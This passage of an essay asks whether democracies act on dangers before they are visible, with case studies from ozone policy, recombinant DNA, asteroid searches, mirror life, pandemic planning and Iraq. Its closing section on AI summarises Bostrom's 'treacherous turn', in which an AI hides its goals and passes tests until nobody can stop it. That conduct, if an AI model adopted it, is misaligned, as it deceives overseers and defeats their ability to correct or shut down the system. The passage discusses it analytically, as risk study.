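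Final death tolls can also hide a weakness in the early response. Knutsen and Kolvani cite work by José Antonio Cheibub and colleagues, who found that democracies reacted more slowly and waited for more deaths before imposing restrictions such as lockdowns. This is close to what Bostrom would predict. Governments had many months to make up for a slow start, but they might not have that much time with a faster and much deadlier virus.

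### Climate policy

Climate change is a better test of foresight, because most of the harm still lies ahead. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer, 2009) compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. It found that more democratic countries made stronger political commitments to limit climate change, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. Bättig and Bernauer attributed this partly to free riding, since each country can benefit from others' cuts, and partly to the low weight people give to future benefits.

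Porter and Gibbons cite a similar conclusion by the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who thinks democracies do better at most on environmental problems that are local or technically easy to solve. Existential risks are neither local nor technically easy. A democracy's voters can see a polluted river and demand that somebody clean it up, but they cannot clean up the atmosphere without other countries. This pattern suggests that success against famine may not carry over to global dangers, though it does not show that dictatorships would do better.

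### Separating elections from everything else

Democracies tend to be richer than other countries, and rich countries can afford hospitals and food reserves whether or not they hold elections. In the 2026 data on Covid-19, the correlation between income and liberal democracy was 0.58, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Researchers can control for income, but controls can also hide benefits of democracy. If elections lead governments to prepare for epidemics, a model that compares only equally prepared countries will leave out some of their benefit.

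Even where democracies do better, Porter and Gibbons doubt that the reason is elections rather than liberal institutions such as secure rights and the rule of law. The usual measures cannot settle this. V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines elections with civil liberties and limits on the government, so any of these could explain why countries with high scores do better. Corruption is just as hard to separate from liberal democracy. The researchers left it out of their models of democracy partly because the two had a correlation of -0.80 in the 2026 data.

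To test properly which part of democracy saves lives, researchers would need many countries with free speech and independent courts but no competitive elections. British-ruled Hong Kong came close for part of its history, but one city is not enough. The distinction matters little, though, if a country's only realistic alternative to democracy is an ordinary autocracy, because the country would probably lose free speech, independent courts and competitive elections together.

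Autocracies dominated by one person also showed no obvious advantage, even if their rulers could act faster by ignoring parliaments and courts. The seven that the 2026 preprint identifies averaged 229 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 for non-island places, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of these studies measure how governments responded once people were dying. The 2026 data include one figure closer to prevention, a correlation of 0.59 between liberal democracy and scores on a 2019 index of epidemic preparedness. Richer countries were also better prepared, and allowing for income reduces the correlation to roughly 0.33. This is modest evidence that democracies prepare more, but the index relied on public information, which open governments publish more readily. Epidemics were also a familiar danger long before 2019, and no comparison of countries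 covers a danger that had never struck anyone.

### Voting to protect the next group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that isolates one part of the problem. Groups of five people shared a pool of 100 units, which were worth money, and each person could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another five people; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Later players had no say in the decision and could never repay anyone for holding back.

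When each player decided alone, the groups almost always destroyed the pool. Most players were willing to take a sustainable share, but a minority took far more. When each player instead proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals, the groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting did not work when it bound only some of the players.

An invented example shows why the vote helps so much. Suppose two people in three want to take 10 units, and the rest want 20. If everyone in a group of five acts alone, one player who takes 20 pushes the total to 60, so all five must be restrained. The chance of that is 13 per cent. With a binding vote, three restrained players are enough, and the chance rises to 79 per cent. If the vote binds three people and leaves two free, it falls to 33 per cent. Hauser and colleagues also found that voting reassured people who were willing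 to hold back as long as others did.

This result is evidence against Jonas's view that people who do not exist yet are powerless in a democracy. Players with no stake in the pool's future voted to save it for strangers. But they voted directly on one simple question and knew exactly how much they could safely take. Real voters mostly choose between politicians, who differ on dozens of other issues.

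The experiment also compares voting with having no government, which is easy to outperform. In the invented example, suppose that the group picked one player at random to set the same share for everybody, and that the pool then survived 67 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent under a vote and 13 per cent with no government. Most of the improvement would come from having a rule that binds everyone. A player who had to win re-election by promising larger shares might do worse than either the vote or the randomly chosen player, but the experiment did not test this.

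### A danger line that nobody can see

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when nobody can impose a binding rule, as is usually the case between countries. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups of ten students had to contribute enough poker chips to avoid a disaster. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few, each player lost €15. The players could make proposals and pledges beforehand, but these were not binding.

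When the threshold needed to prevent disaster was exactly 150 chips, most groups reached it. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, players contributed much less and disaster became almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference.

The reason is that an uncertain threshold makes a single chip worth less to the player who pays for it. If the group is on course for exactly 150 chips and the threshold is known to be 150, a player who withholds a €1 chip causes the disaster and loses €15. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, withholding one chip raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That costs the player 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid back, so keeping the euro leaves the player 80 cents better off. The same chip is worth €2 to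 the group as a whole, so each player has a reason not to contribute even though everyone would be better off if everyone did.

Better science could change this, but only if it narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough. For a range of R chips, the last chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to the player who contributes it, which is more than its €1 cost only if R is below about 16. Contributing makes sense when players know the threshold is between 145 and 155, but not when they know only that it is between 140 and 160. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found a dividing line of this kind. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, and almost always failed when it was large. Research that halved the uncertainty might therefore achieve nothing if the remaining range was still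 too wide.

These games had no elections, parties or ignorant voters, and the players risked their own money. They still failed to prevent a disaster that they knew would come unless they contributed enough. Some of the failure blamed on democracy may therefore come from bargaining between independent actors who do not know where the danger begins. Ten dictatorships would have the same problem, and so would ten countries run by wise assemblies chosen by lot if each put its own citizens first.

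If a binding vote made all ten players contribute the same amount, giving all 20 chips would cost each player €1 overall and rule out the disaster. Giving only the ten cheap chips would leave each with an expected loss of about €11, so even a selfish player should vote for the maximum. This is only arithmetic from the rules of the game, but it suggests that the players lack an authority that can enforce an agreement. Creating one for the whole world would bring back the danger of a tyranny that nobody could escape.

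Governments that face extinction have far more at stake than students who can lose €15 in a game. They can also punish a country that breaks its promises, which the players could not do, and they negotiate for years instead of an hour. The games can show that a certain arrangement is enough to produce failure, but not how much of the real neglect of existential risk it explains.

### Comparing governments on dangers that have not struck

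Better evidence would come from measuring what governments do before a disaster. Independent inspectors could score every country's precautions against dangers that nobody has experienced, such as an engineered virus that could end civilisation. They would need to visit laboratories and test whether the rules work, because a country can publish an impressive plan and ignore it. Researchers could then follow countries as their institutions changed. If precautions lapsed when a country lost competitive elections but kept its free press and independent courts, that would suggest elections had helped to maintain them. A lapse only after the press and courts went too would support Porter and Gibbons's doubt. Few countries lose one without soon losing the other, so the study might take decades.

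A laboratory experiment combining the two games could answer a narrower question more quickly. Groups of players would act as countries, with an uncertain threshold for disaster and a pool that later players inherit. Some countries would elect a leader every few rounds, some would draw one by lot, and others would keep the same leader throughout. If elected leaders contributed less than leaders chosen by lot from the same kind of people, elections would be part of the problem. If every kind of leader contributed too little until the countries could make binding agreements, changing how each country chooses its government would not be enough.

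## Whether democracies have acted before the harm was visible

In a few cases, scientists or intelligence agencies described a danger that nobody had yet seen, and democratic governments had to decide what to do about it. These cases are closer to Bostrom's problem than famines or Covid-19 are. Bostrom called acting on such dangers difficult, so a single success does not refute him. The more useful questions are what kinds of action democracies managed to take, what those actions cost, and how much of the danger people had seen when governments acted.

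### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They argued that CFCs would rise slowly into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light, and scientists had linked its loss to skin cancer only three years earlier. *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer* (1975), in the Environmental Law Reporter, described a Harvard forecast that the layer would shrink by 10 per cent within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate. The physicist Donald Hunten, who had chaired a scientific panel on the problem, said that even if CFCs were completely banned by 1978, the loss would still be 3 per cent by 1990.

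Nobody had yet observed CFCs destroying the ozone layer. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative".

After scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could deplete the ozone layer, American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The Environmental Protection Agency reported in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) that CFC emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before any federal ban. Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975. That same month, SC Johnson, a large manufacturer, stopped using CFCs, although its own scientists said only that the theory "may be possible".

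Federal agencies hesitated for longer. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, records that the Consumer Product Safety Commission refused to act in July 1975 because it thought the evidence insufficient. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences endorsed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer but advised the government to postpone regulation. Two agencies still proposed a phase-out the next month. In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public, which did not require proof of harm. The 1978 ban cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95 per cent, and total American CFC consumption by nearly half, according to the Federal Register (1993), the government's official journal.

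So a democracy restricted a profitable product on the basis of a theory, and ordinary people acted first. This is the clearest counterexample to Bostrom's generalisation, but the sacrifice was small because people could switch to a pump or a roll-on deodorant. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) that the alternatives for cosmetic sprays were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry switched as well. The American ban exempted some medical inhalers and insecticides, and the EPA postponed a decision on refrigerators and air conditioners.

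Sunstein adds that people can easily picture skin cancer, and that the idea of losing the Earth's "protective shield" is vivid. A danger can apparently frighten people before it has hurt anyone, if they already know what the harm looks like. This supports Bostrom's plan to explain dangers in advance, though more for an engineered virus than for something as unfamiliar as vacuum decay.

Most of Western Europe knew of the same theory but did very little. The public was fairly indifferent, and governments listened to producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries, which warned of lost jobs. Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. Since these countries were democracies too, elections alone cannot explain either the American ban or the European inaction.

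American interest also faded. Scientists' estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, and the Reagan administration was sceptical of new restrictions. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not require them to cut CFCs. The convention mentioned CFCs only in an annex listing substances that might affect the ozone layer. Governments were not prepared to go further without a demonstration of harm.

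Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. It fell by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984, according to one paper that year. The scientists most involved in ozone policy had not expected this and were not watching the Antarctic data closely. Several research stations had recorded a drop of about 20 per cent in 1981, but none published its results or checked with the others. Japanese scientists published the first report in 1984 without realising its importance. The danger was therefore visible for about four years before anyone treated it as a warning.

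The ozone hole was only partial evidence of harm from CFCs. Satellite images made the damage visible, but it lay over a continent with almost no inhabitants, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible. Even so, the hole transformed the negotiations over CFCs. In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998. In 1988 a scientific panel set up by NASA confirmed that CFCs were the primary cause.

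Prevention had also become cheaper. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, after progress on substitutes that it could sell around the world. Reagan administration officials disagreed until the president's Council of Economic Advisers found in a study that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion.

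The treaty was worth signing on the EPA's figures even if the theory had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, since the expected benefit would have been about $36 billion. The figures counted cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. But the treaty would still have been worth signing if the figures were far too optimistic. Governments apparently needed the discovery of the ozone hole before they would act, though the expected loss alone was reason enough to sign.

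Sunstein compares this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases, which the Senate opposed by 95 votes to none. The scientific evidence for climate change was also strong by then, but prominent analyses predicted that the treaty would cost the United States more than it gained. Britain and several other European countries took the opposite positions, resisting cuts in CFCs and supporting cuts in greenhouse gases. Sunstein attributes much of this difference to what each government expected to gain or lose. If he is right, visibility is only one factor in whether a democracy acts, and cost may matter more.

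Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the Montreal Protocol controls. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), from the World Meteorological Organization, cites a 2022 assessment's projection that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

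In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment, although no one had fallen ill and no one knew whether such an accident was possible.

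In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that the most dangerous experiments should wait but that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the American government's main funder of medical research, made this approach binding for its grants.

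The feared accidents never happened. As experience accumulated, the agency relaxed its rules, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. The pause had delayed work at a small number of laboratories by several months, and the rules slowed some research for a few years.

Asilomar shows that people can quickly organise precautions against a purely hypothetical danger, but those people were specialists regulating themselves. They understood the danger, most of them knew one another, and they had reason to fear stricter laws if they did nothing. They also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and a voluntary pause could not stop that programme.

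In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of local residents, most of whom knew little about the subject. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research continue with a few extra safeguards, and the city made these law. The board managed fairly well, although Porter and Gibbons doubt that ordinary citizens can judge such questions. However, its members had much more time to learn about the problem than a voter does.

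### Asteroids and the comet that struck Jupiter

By 1980 scientists had good evidence that an asteroid had contributed to the extinction of the dinosaurs. In a 1992 study requested by Congress, a NASA working group proposed six new telescopes to find most of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km wide. The telescopes would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Neither Congress nor NASA funded the network, although the theory was sound, the cost was small for a government, and no industry stood to lose.

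In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. While the fragments were still falling, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to tell NASA to plan a catalogue of large comets and asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids above 1 km within ten years, and reached it a couple of years late. It found none on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

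The comet supports Bostrom's view in one respect, since sound arguments and a low price had not been enough to prompt action. But it demonstrated the danger on another planet, without harming anyone. Astronomers had also prepared a plan before it arrived, so politicians who suddenly wanted to act had a specific proposal to adopt. This may be one of the more practical benefits of thinking about a danger early.

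The search for smaller asteroids has a similar history. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but it underfunded the search for years, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's budget for finding asteroids then roughly doubled, to about $40 million a year.

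### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. Mirror life would be an organism, probably a bacterium, built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and had given it up. The group recommended that governments not permit attempts to create mirror bacteria and that funders declare that they would not pay for them.

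The public has seen no harm from mirror life. Glickstein (2026) says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research institute RAND, that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years. The first convincing demonstration of the danger might be an organism that nobody could bring back under control, so there may be no safe way to wait for proof.

Scientists responded quickly to the risk of mirror life, but governments have been slower. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in the French research magazine CNRS Le journal, reports that the international scientific community has taken up the issue, with conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 funded partly by philanthropic foundations. In June, some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). Glickstein's guide,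 published in November 2026, describes policy discussions as "emerging" and explains the basic science to officials who may be new to the subject.

A ban on making mirror organisms should cause little disruption, because no company sells them and few scientists want to make them. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" they should not be made. But preventing this is proving harder than that agreement suggests, because individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, and some of the tools for making them, such as a mirror version of the machinery that builds proteins, would also bring a mirror organism closer. Any useful rule has to stop research at some point short of the organism, and scientists disagree about where.

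If it takes ten years or more, a slow response could still come in time. The case tests whether governments will adopt binding rules based on an argument alone, and so far they have mostly left the problem to scientists.

### Pandemic plans before Covid-19

An influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and milder ones followed in 1957, 1968 and 2009. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's official risk register from 2008 to 2020. Britain was still badly unprepared for Covid-19.

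The official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had prepared mainly for influenza and had not expected a virus that spread widely through people without symptoms. The 2017 National Risk Register treated other new infectious diseases as a separate risk that might kill up to 100 people in Britain, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. Planners also concentrated on coping with the deaths from a pandemic and gave little thought to stopping its spread, so the country had no system for large-scale testing and tracing.

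Even Britain's plans for influenza were weak, although the government had put the danger at the top of its list of risks. Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of a severe influenza pandemic, found that the country could not cope with one. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had carried out fewer than half of the resulting recommendations, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for a disorderly exit from the European Union.

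In 2005, when bird flu had killed only a few dozen people, all in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, and received most of it. The US government handed out about 85 million high-quality masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 pandemic but did not replace most of them. So a democracy can act before a disaster and still be unready when it comes, because prevention has to continue for years after people lose interest.

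Some countries that had recently suffered from related viruses did much better at first. In 2015 an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people in South Korea, and the government changed the law so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly in an emergency. Taiwan had reorganised its response to epidemics after SARS in 2003. Both democracies had extensive testing or tracing in place early in 2020. This fits Bostrom's view that a demonstration makes action easier, and shows a fairly small one can be enough. The 2009 pandemic may have had the opposite effect in Britain, where it was much milder than officials had feared.

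Britain's current method of assessing risks would still leave out most existential risks. Mengesha and colleagues say that the country's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and any risk with an estimated chance below 1 in 100,000 a year. The first rule excludes mirror life, and the second excludes an asteroid more than 1 km wide, which by Bostrom's figure hits the Earth about once in half a million years. Officials need some cut-off because they can't study everything, but one based on expected loss would make more sense than one based on probability alone. A danger at the 1 in 100,000 threshold that would kill all 69 million people in Britain has an expected loss of about 690 lives a year, more than two-fifths of the number who die on British roads.

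### Iraq

In 2003 democracies acted against a danger that nobody had seen. The American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. President Bush argued in October 2002 that "we cannot wait for the final proof", because that proof might come as a mushroom cloud. His argument is very close to Bostrom's reasoning about visible demonstrations. The House of Representatives authorised the use of force by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. The House of Commons approved the war by 412 to 149, and about seven in ten Americans supported it when it began.

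American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpiles in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The invasion and the conflict that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops, and cost the United States more than $800 billion.

The Iraq War shows that voters will sometimes support an extremely costly response to an invisible threat. But these voters had seen the attacks of 11 September 2001. Although Iraq had played no part in them, the attacks made the speculative danger from Iraq seem more believable and made many people more willing to use force. Unlike a laboratory accident, the threat also had a villain in Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors for years.

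Waiting would also have been unusually valuable. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and their leader, Hans Blix, said in March 2003 that they needed months, not years, to finish. By invading that month, the governments gave up a chance to learn without a war whether the danger was real. Bostrom defends preemptive force only as a last resort, so his argument does not justify this war, but the leaders who started it also said they had run out of alternatives. Elections and a free press did not expose the mistake in time, though France and Germany, also democracies, opposed the war.

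### Cheap precautions and costly ones

This table compares the cases. In it, a partial demonstration is one that made the danger visible without seriously harming the public that had to pay for protection.

| Case | What people had seen | Cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | Nothing | Low | Nearly halved American CFC use |
| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Nothing | Low | No known harm; later rules relaxed |
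| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nothing | Low for a narrow ban | Undecided |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Partial: the ozone hole | Moderate, and far below the benefits | CFCs almost eliminated |
| Search for large asteroids, 1998 | Partial: a comet striking Jupiter | Low | Over 90 per cent found |
| British pandemic plans before 2020 | Full for influenza, partial for coronaviruses | Moderate | Badly unready |
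| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | No weapons, but a full demonstration of terrorism | Very high | No weapons found |

All the successes required little sacrifice compared with what was at stake. Each dealt with a single product, technique or kind of object. The restrictions fell on a few companies or laboratories, and most people hardly had to change how they lived. None involved anything like the universal surveillance that Bostrom describes, or even a large tax.

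Specialists started all of these efforts but did not always lead them to the end. Biologists ran the pause on recombinant DNA almost by themselves, and astronomers designed the asteroid search. In the ozone case, American consumers turned against spray cans before their government did, and the Senate voted 80 to 2 in 1987 to demand strong action. Democracies can therefore act on theory even when voters are paying attention. These cases suggest that specialists can manage without the public when a precaution is small, but need its support when a whole industry has to change.

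Low cost was not enough to make democracies act. Governments put off the asteroid search until a comet hit Jupiter, and Western Europe kept using CFC sprays although substitutes were available. A demonstration of the danger was not enough either, as Britain's plans for influenza show. Democracies seem to have acted most reliably when a precaution was cheap, someone had already worked out what to do, and the danger was easy to picture.

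None of these seven cases shows a democracy accepting a heavy peacetime burden to prevent an accident or natural disaster that people knew only from theory. The two clear examples of expensive action on an unseen danger are the Manhattan Project and the invasion of Iraq. Both involved a human enemy, and the first came during a war and the second after an attack. Bostrom's generalisation is therefore too strong for cheap precautions but may well be right for expensive ones. Seven cases are too few to settle the question, and another historian would have chosen different ones.

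### When prevention leaves nothing to see

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because successful prevention looks much like a false alarm. The feared accidents with recombinant DNA never happened, which may be because biologists were careful or because there was never much danger. Most biologists now think the original fears were exaggerated, but nobody knew that in 1974.

The historical record can make governments look worse at preventing disasters than they are, because a precaution that worked can look like one that was unnecessary. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, 10 of which are correct, and governments heed 30 of them at random. On average, governments will prevent three disasters, take 27 unnecessary precautions, and ignore seven correct warnings that are followed by disasters. A historian would see seven obvious failures and 30 precautions with no visible benefit, and might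 conclude that governments never act in time, even though they acted on three of the 10 correct warnings.

People looking for successes can credit a decision with too much foresight because it turned out well. The 1978 ban on CFC sprays is famous, and looks wise in hindsight, partly because the ozone hole over the South Pole later showed that the danger was real. None of the ban's supporters had predicted that hole. A few years after the ban, Resources for the Future, a research institute, asked whether the campaign had been "a prime example of environmental alarmism", though it found that the evidence of harm was growing. Some American delegates regretted the ban in 1982, and their doubts were reasonable on the evidence they had. If the Antarctic had behaved as the early models predicted, their view might have prevailed.

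More than ten years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, *Doomsday Déjà vu*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, argued that the threat from ozone depletion had been "far less serious and imminent than originally stated". Some early forecasts were wrong. But the skin cancer forecasts were for a world that kept using CFCs, and most of the cases were expected decades later, so their absence in the 1990s was no evidence that the treaty had been unnecessary.

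The ozone treaty is unusual because scientists can estimate what it achieved by measuring the ozone-destroying chemicals still in the air, whereas they cannot measure an epidemic that did not start in 1975. In 2026 the Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, after one of the smallest in decades the year before, according to the World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin (2026). NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, blamed unusual weather and estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. A voter who saw only the change in the hole's size might think the treaty was failing.

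## Whether smaller incidents bring action in time: the case of artificial intelligence

A comet striking Jupiter and a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica both prompted governments to act before many people were harmed. Artificial intelligence (AI) might produce similar partial demonstrations. Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers expect strict and expensive measures to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses. That is less gloomy than Bostrom's view, if the incidents come early enough and people draw the right lesson from them.

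### How a disaster gets a law passed

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. He concluded that governments act when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal and the political mood is favourable. A disaster, which he called a focusing event, can draw attention to a problem quickly. But he thought it seldom did so alone, and that the opportunity to act soon passed.

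Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), defined focusing events more narrowly, as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group. The public learns about the event at almost the same time as policymakers, which leaves officials and companies little chance to prepare a reassuring account.

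One of his main cases is the spill from the oil tanker Exxon Valdez, which released about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for roughly 14 years without passing a comprehensive law. It passed one within 17 months of the accident, by 360 votes to none in the House and 99 to none in the Senate. The long argument probably helped, because legislators already had drafts to work from.

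A bigger disaster does not always bring a bigger response. The Deepwater Horizon accident of 2010 killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, but Congress passed no safety law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the earlier spill.

### How a near miss can reassure

People can see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened or as proof that the system coped. NASA's managers took the second view of the foam that kept falling off the space shuttle's fuel tank. The shuttles kept landing safely, so managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam broke open Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died. Investigators later found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights for which they had pictures.

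Safe landings are some evidence of safety, but less than people tend to think. Suppose foam came off on 64 shuttle flights without a disaster. If the true risk had been 4.6 per cent per flight, 64 safe flights in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. At that risk, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the next 50 flights would be about 90 per cent.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people whether a rover on Mars should keep driving through bad weather. Everyone received the same estimate of the chance of damage, but people who also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to choose to keep driving.

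The effect depends on how people hear about the event. Dillon and Tinsley found in a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin that people took more precautions when an account of a near miss stressed how easily it could have ended badly. Real companies seem to behave similarly. Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen found in a 2016 study that US airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

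### Whether a dangerous AI would give itself away

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that AI might give no useful warning. If an AI knows that its developers would not accept its goals, its best strategy while it is weak is to behave well, because they would otherwise shut it down or change it. It has a reason to act on its real goals only once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this change in behavior the treacherous turn.

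He did expect some accidents along the way. In his story, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, and engineers respond by building more intelligent systems that make fewer mistakes. People wrongly conclude from years of experience that smarter AI is safer AI. They then build a system intelligent enough to deceive them, and its good behaviour in tests reassures them further.

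Good behaviour in tests might prove little about whether an AI system is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a new system has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a safe system would never misbehave in tests. If a dangerous system would misbehave half the time, a clean test lowers the chance of danger to 11 per cent. If it would hide its goals and pass 99 per cent of the time, a clean test lowers the chance only to 19.8 per cent.

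The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects something like a "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad values would reveal them by accident before it became good enough at deception to hide them. Deceiving experts for years is difficult, and a system would have to avoid being caught while it was still learning to do it well.

Imperfect containment also makes early incidents likely. Mengesha thinks that even precautions that work 99 per cent of the time are unlikely to contain every failure. If each of a hundred independent tests had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. This is a reason to expect incidents from flawed systems in general, but a system deliberately waiting for a better opportunity might not cause any.

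### Warnings and laws before the incidents

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No AI had caused anything like a catastrophe, but the public had seen what the technology could do after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT six months earlier.

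Governments responded quite quickly. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests. The following month 28 countries, including China and the United States, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration recognising AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

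The European Union's AI Act has lasted longer. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later added rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act became law in 2024.

American states also acted before the incidents of 2026. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2025 he signed a milder one, which legislators had weakened after lobbying by technology companies, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. By October 2026 New York and Illinois had similar laws. The three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

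The US federal government took its strongest known step in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take offline two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, reports that Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. The White House also set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models.

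### The incidents of summer 2026

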